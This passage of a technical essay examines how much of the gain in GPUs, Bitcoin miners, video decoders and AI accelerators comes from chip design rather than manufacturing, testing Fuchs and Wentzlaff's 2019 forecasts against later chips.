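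From the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, the ray-tracing result looks much like the one for conventional rendering. The RTX 5090 has 33% more RT cores, and with ray tracing on at 4K, KitGuru found it 30% faster in *Alan Wake 2* and 37% faster in *Black Myth: Wukong*.

Yet the RT core seems to have a lot of room for improvement. Pan, Avalos Baddouh and colleagues (2026), in *Ray-by-Ray*, sent 16 warps at once to an RT core in an RTX 5090. Twelve finished early and four had to wait, so the core evidently holds 12 warps at a time. It still held only 12 when each warp had one active ray instead of 32. The core apparently reserves space for all 32 rays, whether or not they are active, and keeps that space until the last ray in the warp has finished. An older RTX 3070 behaved the same way.

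Pan and colleagues propose assigning the space ray by ray, so that new rays can replace finished ones. In simulation, this made ray tracing 1.91 times as fast on average and added 0.19% to the chip's area. The baseline was a simulated GPU, so a real RTX 5090 might gain less. But if even half of the improvement carried over, the gain would exceed the one from the RTX 4090 to the 5090, with no new manufacturing process and almost no extra transistors. Fixed graphics hardware was therefore probably not near its limit eight years after the first RT cores.

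### Upscaling and generated frames

Two other techniques raise frame rates by rendering only some of the displayed pixels. Upscaling renders a frame at low resolution and fills in the missing pixels, using earlier frames and the known motion of objects. Nvidia's version, DLSS, uses a neural network that runs on the matrix units. Frame generation creates new frames between the rendered ones. According to StorageReview, DLSS 4 on the RTX 50 series can add up to three generated frames for each rendered frame.

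The two savings multiply. If a game renders only one frame in four, and only a quarter of the pixels in that frame, the pipeline computes one-sixteenth of the pixels displayed and the neural networks supply the rest. Nvidia advertises speedups of up to 8 times, which is less than 16 because the networks take time to run and some work doesn't depend on resolution.

Frame-rate comparisons depend on whether generated frames are counted. Nvidia claimed that the RTX 5090 was up to twice as fast as the RTX 4090, but KitGuru measured it at 1.22 to 1.29 times the 4090's speed without generated frames. The RTX 40 series launched with one generated frame per rendered frame, while the RTX 5090 can generate three. That increase doubles the number of displayed frames even if both cards render at the same speed.

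The extra frames arguably count as a specialization return. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's definition includes better algorithms, and a game's image doesn't have to be exact the way a Bitcoin hash does. Rasterization is itself a set of approximations that players accept because the result looks good enough. If players can't tell the difference, a chip that reaches the same result with a fraction of the work has improved at its task. PC Gamer takes this view of the RTX 5090, writing that the "fake frames" matter "not a whit" during play.

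The objection is that the task has changed. A game rendered at 60 frames a second responds to the player every 17 milliseconds. Adding three generated frames after each rendered one raises the display rate to 240 frames a second and makes motion look smoother, but the game still responds only every 17 milliseconds, so the controls don't feel like those of a game rendered at 240. The response can even get slower, because the card has to finish the next rendered frame before it can create the ones in between.

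Errors are also harder to control than in video. A codec predicts most of each frame too, but the encoder has the real frame and sends a correction. A graphics card has no real frame to check against, so any mistake appears on screen. PC Gamer's enthusiastic review lists the new DLSS model among the card's weaknesses because it "feels very v1.0". This criticism and the favorable verdict on generated frames are one reviewer's impressions, not measurements of image quality.

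Part of the gain from upscaling doesn't need specialized hardware either. KitGuru tested *Black Myth: Wukong* with TSR, an upscaler built into the game's engine that runs on ordinary shader cores. At 4K, the RTX 5090 reached 58 frames a second at full resolution without ray tracing. With ray tracing at a very high setting and TSR working from 67% of the resolution in each direction, or 45% of the pixels, it reached 57. On this card, upscaling saved about as much rendering time as ray tracing added. The matrix units account only for the speed or quality that DLSS adds beyond such software.

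Upscaling has a stronger case for being counted than frame generation, because every upscaled frame still responds to the player. Reviewers could measure its gain as codec engineers measure theirs, by scoring upscaled frames against fully rendered ones and comparing cards at equal quality. They would also need to test generated frames for delay. Until they publish such results for the same games and cards, it is safer to calculate the return on chip design from the rendered frame rate, and by that measure the RTX 5090 gained almost nothing from design.

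## Why gains level off and how the 2019 forecasts have fared

In all three histories, most of the later gains came from manufacturing, although designers kept finding some improvements. Fuchs and Wentzlaff offered an explanation for this and forecast how good miners, decoders and graphics chips could become on what they took to be the last manufacturing process. Chips made since then allow a partial check of that forecast.

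### Three causes and a paradox

In their SIGARCH essay, Fuchs and Wentzlaff give three reasons why design gains run out. Some tasks, such as Bitcoin mining, are confined, meaning they have a simple, fixed form in hardware, so a reasonable first design leaves little to improve. Other tasks are massively parallel, so a chip gets faster mainly by adding processing units, as graphics chips do. More units need more transistors, and the power limit restricts how many can run at once, so these gains stop when manufacturing stops improving. Finally, domains mature. Engineers have studied video decoding for three decades, and recent decoders use similar building blocks.

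These causes overlap. Mining is even more parallel than graphics, and its designs have converged too, with the best machines from three makers within 4% of one another. But convergence is weak evidence that a design is near its limit, because trying something different is expensive, so companies have good reason to stay close to a design that works. Bitdeer paid TSMC $52.8 million for one mining chip's tape-out, the step that sends a finished design to the foundry, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Touts 9.7J/TH Efficiency in A3 Bitcoin Chip Tests* (2025). Graphics hardware was also a mature field by 2014, yet Nvidia's Maxwell rendered about 1.5 times as many frames per transistor as the chip before it.

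Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out that the properties that make a task worth specializing for also limit later gains, so the tasks that get the best chips run out of improvements soonest. Designers can wire a task into a chip only if the task is simple and stable. Extra circuits help only if the work splits into independent parts, and a company can recover its design costs only if people still need the task done years later.

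### The limits of a fixed graph

The theoretical part of the argument represents a computation as a dataflow graph. Each input, operation and output is a point, and a line connects two points when one uses the other's result. The graph's depth is the number of steps on its longest path. Its width is the largest number of values a chip could usefully compute at once.

For example, one way to add eight numbers is to add them in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two. The graph of this calculation has seven additions and 14 lines leading into them. It is three additions deep and four wide.

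Fuchs and Wentzlaff sort design techniques into three kinds:

- Simplification makes the hardware smaller. One adder can do all seven additions in turn, and a one-bit adder can do them bit by bit. The hardware can't shrink below a few gates, and the time grows with the number of lines in the graph.
- Partitioning divides the work among copies of a circuit. Four adders finish the sum in three steps. A fifth would have nothing to do, and no number of adders could finish in two steps.
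- Heterogeneity gives different parts of the task their own circuits, often by fusing several operations into one. In the extreme case, the chip does no arithmetic and looks up the answer in a table that covers every possible input.

The lookup table quickly becomes absurdly large. Replacing the seven small additions that sum eight 4-bit numbers takes a table of 2³² entries of 7 bits each, or 3.8 gigabytes. For eight 32-bit numbers, the table needs 2²⁵⁶ entries. Real designs fuse only a few operations at a time, as mining chips do with carry-save adders.

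| Technique at its limit | Hardware needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | a constant number of gates | grows with the number of lines |
| Partitioning | grows with the width | grows with the depth |
| Heterogeneity | doubles with each extra input bit | grows with the number of inputs |

Memory and wiring have similar limits. If a chip has a separate wire for every line in the graph, the time it needs to deliver all its data grows only with the graph's depth. Using just enough wires to connect all the points is cheaper, but data may then have to pass through many points on the way.

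Each attempt by a Bitcoin miner takes 128 sequential rounds, but the number of nonces it can try at once is practically unlimited. Partitioning therefore never reaches the limit set by the computation graph, and the miner's speed depends on how much silicon its owner can buy and power.

These limits are growth rates, so they leave out constant factors. Intel saved energy by replacing flip-flops with latches, and mining companies saved it by lowering the voltage, but neither change altered the graph or its limits. The theory therefore shows that design gains must end, but it can't show whether a given chip can still improve by a factor of 1.1 or 10.

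### Sixteen simulated kernels

Fuchs and Wentzlaff simulated accelerators for 16 kernels, the small programs at the core of larger ones, to find out where gains come from. The kernels included AES encryption, sorting, matrix multiplication and a search through a network. The simulations used Aladdin, a tool that estimates an accelerator's speed and power use before anyone designs it in detail.

For each kernel, they tested 1,820 combinations, doubling the number of parallel parts from 1 up to 524,288 and trying 13 degrees of simplification on seven manufacturing processes from 45 to 5 nm. They compared the results with a 45 nm design that used neither partitioning nor simplification.

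One kernel, a 3D stencil, recalculates every point in a three-dimensional grid from its neighbours. Partitioning made it faster on every process until no parallel work remained. After that, extra circuits on the older processes mostly sat idle. The kernel still gained some speed on the newer processes, because their circuits were fast enough to fit several fused operations into one clock cycle. The most energy-efficient design used a 5 nm process, was partitioned until more partitioning no longer made it faster, and was simplified as far as possible without slowing it down.

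Across the 16 kernels, most of the speedup came from partitioning and most of the energy savings came from better transistors. Partitioning needs more transistors, so Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute both gains to manufacturing, which makes the specialization return low.

For speed, that conclusion depends on how they divide the credit between manufacturing and specialization. The rule in the simulations would credit manufacturing with the 4,034-fold speedup that the gene-alignment accelerator Darwin gets from its parallel units. But Dally and colleagues report that each unit occupies only 0.004 mm² at 40 nm, so all 4,096 fit into about 16 mm². Specialization made the units small enough to copy thousands of times. In the conference keynote *The Future of Computing*, Dally (2019) says that specialization brings efficiency, which allows parallelism, which brings speed.

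The energy result is harder to dispute this way, because adding copies of a circuit doesn't reduce the energy each operation uses. It also matters more, since power is the main limit on most large chips.

### When the graph changes

The theoretical limits hold for one fixed graph, but a designer can often choose another. Adding eight numbers one after another creates a chain of seven additions, each needing the previous result, so partitioning the work across extra adders doesn't speed it up. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, reduces the depth from seven to three because extra adders can work in parallel.

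Fuchs and Wentzlaff allow for such changes when they measure real chips, because their specialization return includes gains from better algorithms. The theoretical limits therefore cover less than the measured return does. They argue from past progress that new algorithms won't keep gains from leveling off in mature tasks, since algorithms for well-studied problems have improved much more slowly than transistors.

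Darwin shows how much a new graph can matter. To place a stretch of DNA in a genome, a program first filters out unlikely positions and then aligns the DNA with those that remain. An existing program, GraphMap, filters heavily and passes on only about three candidates, because alignment is slow on a CPU. Dally and colleagues calculate that a chip running this algorithm would be only four to five times as fast as the software, since filtering is limited by memory bandwidth. They switched to an algorithm that filters lightly and passes on about 1,680 candidates. Dally gives the effect of each step:

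| Change | Effect on total speed |
|---|---|
| New algorithm, still in software | 2.1× slower |
| Alignment moved to hardware | 380× faster |
| Four memory channels for filtering | 3.9× faster |
| Filtering counts kept in on-chip memory | 15.6× faster |
| Filtering and alignment at the same time | 1.4× faster |
| All changes together | about 15,000× faster |

The new algorithm performed worse on a CPU but far better on a specialized chip, so an engineer who tested it only in software would have rejected it.

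Dally's other example is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true or false values that meet a long list of conditions. Each time the program sets a value, it has to work out what follows from it. Dally's accelerator does this by checking the new value against all the conditions at once. It makes more comparisons than a clever search would, but it takes 1 to 5 clock cycles per step, while a CPU takes roughly 800 to 2,100.

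In both examples, though, an accelerator replaced software, so the gains include a platform change. For tasks that already have their own chips, the freedom to change the algorithm depends on how exact the result must be. The Bitcoin network accepts only correct hashes, and AsicBoost, the largest algorithmic improvement published since the first ASICs, saved about 20%. A video decoder has to reproduce the standard's output exactly, so big changes require a new standard. A graphics card only has to produce an image that players accept, so upscaling could cut the number of rendered pixels by more than half. The limits of a fixed graph therefore apply closely to mining but only loosely to graphics.

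### Forecasts for a last process

To forecast the remaining gains, Fuchs and Wentzlaff took the best chips at each level of physical potential and extended the trend to 5 nm. They fitted two curves:

linear: gain = a × potential + b

logarithmic: gain = a × log(potential) + b

Suppose a chip with a potential of 1 scores 1 and one with a potential of 10 scores 10. For a potential of 100, the linear curve predicts a score of 100, but the logarithmic curve predicts only 19 because it adds 9 for every tenfold increase in potential. On the linear curve, designers keep making equally good use of new transistors, while on the logarithmic one, each further transistor helps less.

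Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that the linear curve generally fitted performance better, because adding parallel units raises throughput steadily. The logarithmic curve generally fitted energy efficiency better. They give the results from both curves as a range for each task. They assumed the largest die in the table for performance and the smallest for energy efficiency.

| Task | Further performance | Further energy efficiency | Die sizes | Power limit |
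|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | 3–130× | 1.2–14× | 1.68–16 mm² | 7 W |
| Graphics | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× | 40–815 mm² | 345 W |
| Bitcoin mining | 2–20× | 1.4–5× | 11.1–504 mm² | 500 W |

The 2019 forecasts used 5 nm as the endpoint of transistor scaling because an industry roadmap did. *Arch2030* (2016), a report on the future of computer architecture research, also describes an emerging consensus that this kind of scaling would end within three more generations, which, counting from 16 nm, were 10, 7 and 5 nm. Foundries have since put 3 and 2 nm into production, with smaller gains at each step, so the forecasts apply only to 5 nm, one process among several.

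### Bitcoin miners against the forecast

The forecast limits for mining are 24.4 and 82.1 billion hashes per joule, or 41 and 12.2 joules per terahash (J/TH). The starting point was about 60 J/TH, judging by the forecast's remaining gains of 1.4 to 5 times.

Miners soon beat the projected logarithmic limit of 41 J/TH for 5 nm chips, which came from the curve that Fuchs and Wentzlaff generally preferred for energy. Bitmain's S19 Pro reached 29.5 J/TH in May 2020 with a 7 nm chip, before miners had any 5 nm machines.

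The linear limit of 12.2 J/TH did much better. The S21 Pro of 2024, the most efficient machine whose chip is undisputedly 5 nm, uses 15 J/TH. But the forecast covers only chips, and a machine's figure also includes cooling and the power supply, as CriptoNoticias points out. If the power supply loses a tenth of the power, as in the San Diego model, the S21 Pro's chips use at most 13.5 J/TH, about 11% more than the limit.

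Its successor, the S21 XP, uses 13.5 J/TH, but sources disagree about its process. D-Central's list of chips says it has the same 5 nm chip as the S21 Pro, the BM1370, while D-Central's *Bitmain Antminer S21 XP* describes that chip as 3 nm. nicosmid's *The Next Squeeze in Bitcoin Mining* lists the whole S21 series as 5 nm, which seems more likely since both D-Central pages name the same chip. If so, the chips in the air-cooled version use about 12.2 J/TH, which matches the forecast limit, and the water-cooled version, which Fidelity lists at 12 J/TH for the entire machine, is slightly more efficient than that limit.

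Tests of bare chips give lower numbers, but they are a poor basis for judging the forecast because complete machines use more energy per terahash. Bitdeer (2024) reports that its SEAL02 chip measured 13.5 J/TH in an "ultra power-saving mode" and that the machine using it needs 16.5. Bitdeer (2025) reports 9.7 J/TH for the next chip, SEAL03, and projects 11–12 for its machine. Bitdeer (2026) gives 6–7 J/TH for a SEAL04 chip, while the best machine in the matching A4 series uses 9.45.

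That last machine uses 35–58% more energy per hash than the chip did in the test. Power supplies and pumps are unlikely to account for so much, so the machine probably runs its chips faster and at a higher voltage.

Because chips trade speed against energy use, one can beat the forecast by running slowly, without having better circuits. Nicosmid says that Bitdeer's machines use TSMC's 4 nm process, which belongs to the 5 nm family. If SEAL03 is made on that process, its 9.7 J/TH is a fifth below the forecast limit. But the forecast assumes a clock speed of 1,400 MHz, while the cheapest design in the San Diego study ran at only 202 MHz.

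Miners have also moved past 5 nm, beginning with MicroBT's use of Samsung's 3 nm process. TechInsights' *Disruptive Event* reports Samsung's claim that this process could use 45% less power than 5 nm. The forecast didn't cover 3 nm, but applying TSMC's stated power saving of 30–34% from 5 to 3 nm would lower the linear limit from 12.2 to between 8.0 and 8.5 J/TH.

Bitmain's S23 XP Hyd, probably a 3 nm machine, uses 8.9 J/TH. Subtracting a tenth for the power supply leaves 8.0 J/TH for its chips, again about at the limit. The match is this close partly by luck, because Bitmain doesn't state the manufacturing process and ratings depend on operating conditions. For instance, ViaBTC's *Best Bitcoin Miners in 2026* notes that the standard S23 Hyd's 9.5 J/TH applies with coolant entering at 35°C.

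Still, miners have followed the linear curve closely from 16 nm onward, which supports the main claim that their efficiency depends on transistors. Fidelity likewise reports that the biggest gains came from TSMC and that changes in chip design brought only incremental ones. But the curve also includes some gains from design. By TSMC's figures, going from 16 to 5 nm improves efficiency by a factor of 3.2 to 4.1, so the forecast's fivefold gain already assumed a specialization return of 1.2 to 1.6. The miners' results disprove the more pessimistic idea that each new transistor would save less and less energy.

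Nobody outside the mining companies can check the performance forecast of 20 to 178 billion hashes per second per square millimetre, because the makers don't publish die sizes. Owners also have little reason to run their chips that fast, because it wastes electricity.

### Graphics and video against the forecast

The graphics forecast looks too low. It put the limit at 1.4 to 2.5 times the speed of the best cards of 2017, which used Nvidia's 16 nm Pascal design. The RTX 4090, made on a version of 5 nm, was 60% faster at 4K than its predecessor, so that step alone exceeded the lower figure. Two generations came between Pascal and the RTX 40 series, and a 25% gain in each would have brought the total to 2.5 times.

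The RTX 4090 also draws 450 watts, above the forecast's cap of 345. A chip of this age can do about 11% more work with 30% more power, according to the fitted curves in Fuchs and Wentzlaff. That would raise the limit from 2.5 to 2.8 times, and the two earlier generations would have had to gain about 32% each. Gains of that size are still plausible, but a proper test would require running the same games on all the cards.

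Absolute speeds can't show whether the 2019 forecast for graphics chips has held, because a modern game does far more work for each pixel than *Portal 2* did. The forecast's upper limit is 2.7 billion pixels a second, or 325 frames a second at 4K. The RTX 5090 renders *Black Myth: Wukong* at 58 frames a second, or about 0.5 billion pixels a second, which is less than half of what the best cards in the 2019 data achieved.

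The forecast of a 1.4 to 1.7 times gain in energy efficiency is even harder to believe. TSMC's figures for the same change of process imply 3.2 to 4.1 times as much work per joule. For the forecast to hold, graphics designers would have had to lose about half of that gain or more, although their median return over the previous six years was 1.2. These figures are a reason to doubt the forecast, but they don't refute it without matched measurements of Pascal and 5 nm cards.

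The forecast for video decoders is so wide that results would be unlikely to fall outside it. Moving from 16 to 5 nm would make a decoder 3.2 to 4.1 times as efficient even with no improvement in design, which is well within the predicted range of 1.2 to 14 times. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's text and chart also give different ranges. The upper forecast for efficiency is about 12 times the lower one in the text but 3.4 times in the chart. For performance, the ratio is 43 in the text and 25 in the chart.

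Products are unlikely to test the performance figures, because even the lower one, 16 billion pixels a second, would decode 8K video at 485 frames a second. A useful test would measure the energy used by a 5 nm decoder and its memory on the same HEVC videos as the older research chips, but makers rarely publish such measurements.

### Dally's case for accelerators

In October 2019, the same year as *The Accelerator Wall*, Bill Dally of Nvidia drew almost the opposite lesson from the manufacturing slowdown. In a keynote, he declared Moore's law dead but argued that accelerators can continue to improve both performance and performance per watt.

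Part of the reasoning is that designers can change the algorithm together with the chip, as they did for Darwin, and can apply specialization to more tasks. Dally and colleagues recommend adding special instructions to a GPU instead of building a separate chip for each task. They estimate that one new instruction would let a GPU match the efficiency of an ASIC for gene alignment. Designers would need to develop only the block for that instruction, which is hundreds to thousands of times less complex than the rest of the system.

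They also expect better design tools. An engineer would write a parallel program and specify where and when each step runs, and software would estimate the time and energy and then generate the circuit. Engineers could then try many more algorithms, which would help if gains have slowed because each attempt costs so much.

Many accelerators could also still benefit from existing manufacturing processes. For a gene-sequencing chip, Dally and colleagues calculate that 40 nm gives the lowest total cost for 100,000 genomes, and that 16 nm becomes worthwhile only at about a million. If demand grows, such a chip can move through several process generations, as Bitcoin miners did after 2013, even if foundries never introduce a new one.

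Most of this concerns tasks that have no specialized chip yet, or only a recent one, so it doesn't contradict Fuchs and Wentzlaff, who also found that returns were still rising in young fields. Dally and colleagues give one example of progress after specialization. MARS, an accelerator for simulating digital circuits, was about 200 times as fast as a Sun workstation of its day. Its engineers then doubled its speed over several years by removing bottlenecks and tuning individual stages. That doubling was valuable, and about what Bitcoin miners and HEVC decoders gained within a single manufacturing process, but much smaller than the original 200-fold gain.

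Both sides expect further gains to come from outside the arithmetic circuits. Dally stresses that memory takes up most of an accelerator's area and power. In the SIGARCH essay, Fuchs and Wentzlaff recommend work on packaging, whole-system design and new kinds of memory that are still improving. The external memory of the 2013 HEVC video decoder chip, for example, used nearly three times as much power as the chip itself, so halving the memory's power would have saved more than eliminating the chip's.

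## Where the gains of AI chips have come from

Neural networks were the only young field among Fuchs and Wentzlaff's case studies, and the only one where they expected the return from chip design to keep rising for a while. AI chips have since improved much faster than miners, decoders or graphics cards. Much of that improvement came from calculating with fewer bits, so the contribution of better design can be seen only by comparing chips at the same number format.

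### Multiplying matrices

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. To compute each output of a typical layer, the chip multiplies every input by a weight, a number set during training, and adds up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, which form a grid called a matrix.

The chip uses each weight once when it processes one set of inputs, but when it processes 1,000 sets together, it multiplies two matrices of a million numbers each. That takes a billion multiplications, so it uses every number 1,000 times. The task is so suitable for specialized hardware because of this reuse.

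Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which has run in its data centres since 2015, exploits the reuse with a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 circuits that each multiply and add. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe the design:

1. The chip loads one weight into each cell of the grid and leaves it there.
2. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right every clock cycle.
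3. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and hands the new sum to the cell below.
4. Finished sums leave the grid at the bottom.

The array reads 256 values per cycle and performs 65,536 multiply-adds with them, so each value read from memory is used in 256 multiply-adds. One instruction can keep the array busy for thousands of cycles, and control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

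Nvidia's GPUs have smaller matrix units called tensor cores, which a shader program can start with a single instruction. In his 2019 keynote, Dally gave the energy of several GPU instructions at 45 nm. Each instruction has an overhead of about 30 picojoules, whatever it does. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic | Overhead | Energy per operation |
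|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add, 16-bit | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiply-adds, 16-bit | 8 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 128 | 130 pJ | 30 pJ | 1.25 pJ |
| Matrix multiplication, 8-bit | 1,024 | 230 pJ | 30 pJ | 0.25 pJ |

Between the first and third rows, energy per operation falls by a factor of 12.6 with no change in number format or manufacturing process.

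### Why text generation waits for memory

Matrix units save energy only if the chip can reuse its data, and a language model reuses little data when it writes text. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that the chip performs about two operations per byte of weights.

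Nvidia's H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second but can read only 3.4 trillion bytes a second from memory, so a program must perform nearly 600 operations per byte read to use the chip's full arithmetic capacity. A program that performs two operations per byte uses about 0.3% of it.

Serving many users together helps because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. In tests of four language models on Nvidia's B200, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that energy per token fell as the batch grew. By the figures above, an H100 would need to serve about 300 users at once before its arithmetic took as long as reading the weights. But the chip also stores intermediate results from each user's earlier text in the KV cache, and it can't share these between users. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory bandwidth limits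 this part of the work at any batch size.

When a chip reads a prompt, by contrast, it has all the tokens in advance and can process them together. It reuses each weight many times, so arithmetic limits its speed. The same is true of training. A chip can therefore improve greatly at training and at reading prompts while hardly improving at writing answers. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) argues that the usual design, a huge die with as much arithmetic as possible, is poorly suited to text generation, and recommends work on memory and networks instead.

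### The first TPU and early FPGA designs

Google started the TPU project in 2013, after projecting that it would have to double its data centres if each user searched by voice for three minutes a day. The chip was in service 15 months later. Jouppi and colleagues found it 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs in the same data centres, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt.

The GPU in that test, Nvidia's K80, was also a 28 nm chip, so better manufacturing can't explain the gap. Number format explains part of it. The TPU used 8-bit integers, while the GPU used floating point, which stores a number's digits and its scale separately. According to figures cited by Jouppi and colleagues, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one. The K80 was also a weak baseline. Google ran it below its top speed to save power, and left out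 Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs because their memory lacked error protection.

Memory limited even this first chip. The TPU had to do about 1,350 multiply-adds per byte of weights read from memory to keep its array busy. Of Google's six main applications, the two image networks did 1,750 and 2,888, but the other four, which made up 90% of the work, did only 64 to 200. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's memory would have tripled the TPU's speed.

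Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied a different group of early designs, which researchers had built on 28 and 20 nm FPGAs to run the image-recognition networks AlexNet and VGG-16. From the slowest design to the fastest, throughput rose about 24-fold for AlexNet and 9-fold for VGG-16, and energy efficiency rose about 14-fold and 7-fold. VGG-16 needs about 20 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, which left designers less room on the chip to tune it.

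For both networks, the specialization return rose as high as 6. Some of that gain came from better algorithms, such as a transform that reduces the number of multiplications in small image filters. Among the fastest designs, the return was flat, and their extra speed came from using more of the FPGA's circuits. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return to rise again with new algorithms, then level off once the field matured.

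### Nvidia's account of its own gains

Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, attributes a decade of Nvidia's progress to four factors. The K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion operations a second, and the H100 performs 4,000 trillion, just over 1,000 times as many. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, adds the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion.

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
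|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit, then 4-bit | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2× |
| Product of the factors | 1,000× | 4,800× |
| Gain in operations per second | 1,015× | 5,076× |

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. If half the weights in every small group are zero, the chip can do the remaining work in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as done in its figures.

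The arithmetic is correct, and the factor of 12.5 for complex instructions matches the energy figures in Dally's 2019 keynote. But the comparison is between different tasks, since the K20X performed 32-bit operations and the B200's figure is for 4-bit operations, half of which it skips. The B200 also uses more power, so Dally puts the gain in efficiency at a factor of 1,250, a quarter of the gain in speed.

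Dally's factor for manufacturing is low. In a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he said he had derived it from performance per watt, and that going by the node names would have given a factor of about seven. TSMC's stated power savings come to a factor of 3.2 to 4.1 from 16 to 5 nm, not counting the step from 28 to 16 nm.

Counting transistors, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff do, changes the breakdown of the gain much more. Nvidia's largest chip of the K20X's generation had 7.1 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion, about 29.3 times as many. Dividing the 5,076-fold gain by 29.3 leaves a factor of 173. Number format and sparsity account for a factor of 64, so everything else, including complex instructions and higher clock speeds, contributed a factor of only 2.7.

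Both calculations can be right. Tensor cores save energy mainly by removing overhead, and Nvidia needed the extra transistors to turn that saving into speed. In both calculations, changes in number format gave the largest gain that didn't come from manufacturing.

Most of these factors have little left to give:

- Complex instructions are nearly finished as a source of gains. Dally says that overhead is down to about 11% in current GPUs, so removing all of it would save roughly a tenth of the energy.
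- Number formats can shrink from 4 bits to 2 and then 1, but accuracy suffers. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, found that 4-bit numbers made two language models 8–9% worse on a standard measure of how well they predict text.
- Sparsity could go further only if networks still work well with more than half of their weights, or of the values passing between layers, set to zero.
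- Nvidia can keep adding dies to a package, which costs more silicon and power each time.

Manufacturing is the only source of gains that recurs without a new idea or a bigger package, but in Dally's account it contributed about as little as sparsity.

### Ampere to Rubin

The next table gives peak speed divided by rated power for Nvidia's data-centre chips, at fixed number formats and without sparsity, and for Google's first TPU. The A100's figures come from Dally's slides hosted by ACM, the H100's from his 2023 slides, and the B200's from Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia's specifications and its power from Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*, which lists two power settings. A large die is about 800 mm², close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print in one piece.

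| Chip | Node | Silicon | Rated power | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit operations per joule | 8-bit operations per joule | Bytes read per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU (2015) | 28 nm | one die, at most 331 mm² | 75 W | 0.034 TB/s | – | 1.2 trillion | 0.5 billion |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | one large die | 400 W | 2 TB/s | 0.8 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 5.0 billion |
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm | one large die | 700 W | 3.4 TB/s | 1.4 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 4.9 billion |
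| B200 (2024) | 4 nm | two large dies | 1,000 W | 8 TB/s | 2.3 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 8.0 billion |
| Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | two large dies | 1,800–2,300 W | 19–22 TB/s | 1.7–2.2 trillion | 7.6–9.7 trillion | 9.6–10.7 billion |

On paper, the A100 was only about 1.3 times as efficient at 8 bits as the 28 nm TPU, despite being made on a far newer process. But the A100 also had to support many other formats and tasks, and its memory was about 60 times as fast.

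Rubin is 1.7 to 2.2 times as efficient as the B200 at 8 bits, but no more efficient, and possibly less, at 16 bits. It has 224 processor clusters where the B200 has 148, and valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2* gives a clock speed 25% higher. Together these should make it 1.9 times as fast, close to the actual 1.8 at 16 bits. Nvidia also used extra transistors to double the work that each tensor core does per clock cycle, which would make Rubin 3.8 times as fast. It is 3.9 times as fast at 8 bits, so the doubling evidently applies only to narrower formats, which Nvidia's customers were moving to.

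Moving other circuits off the main dies also made room for arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *Jensen Math Changes Every Year* describes two small, separate dies that handle Rubin's connections to other chips.

Headline figures obscure these differences. In its keynote slides, Nvidia (2025) promised a Rubin rack 3.3 times as fast as one with Blackwell Ultra, an upgraded B200. The 3.3 comes from dividing Rubin's 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second by Blackwell Ultra's 15,000 trillion without sparsity. In its current specifications, Nvidia lists Rubin at 50,000 trillion with sparsity and 35,000 trillion without, so the like-for-like gain is 2.3 times.

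### Hopper to Blackwell on nearly the same process

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and the B200 to Blackwell. TSMC's 4 nm process is a refinement of its 5 nm process, so the two chips allow a nearly same-node comparison.

Peak speed rose fivefold between the two chips, from 4,000 to 20,000 trillion operations a second. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubled it, and using two dies instead of one doubled it again. Dally's factor for manufacturing rises 1.2-fold, from 2.5 to 3. That leaves 5 ÷ (2 × 2 × 1.2), or 1.04, for better design, or 0.94 with Lynskey's slightly lower figures for the B200. Either way, design added practically nothing to peak speed beyond the new number format.

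The B200 looks better on energy, performing 1.6 times as many 8-bit operations per joule of rated power as the H100. Dividing out the gain from the manufacturing process, using either TSMC's figure of 11% for a refined 5 nm process or Dally's factor of 1.2, would leave a return of 1.3 to 1.4. Some of that return may come from the extra silicon, because each of the B200's dies gets 500 watts, while the H100's single die gets 700.

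Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran compared the B200 with the H200, a Hopper chip with faster memory. The B200 trained a small language model 1.55 times as fast and an image network 1.85 times as fast, with 32% better energy efficiency. But the B200 has two dies, and each did less work in the same time than the H200's single die. Adjusting the 32% for the difference in manufacturing process leaves a return of 1.1 to 1.2. These results deserve some caution because their paper also lists the H200 at 1,515 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 1.5 times what a Hopper chip can do without sparsity.

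### What tests measure

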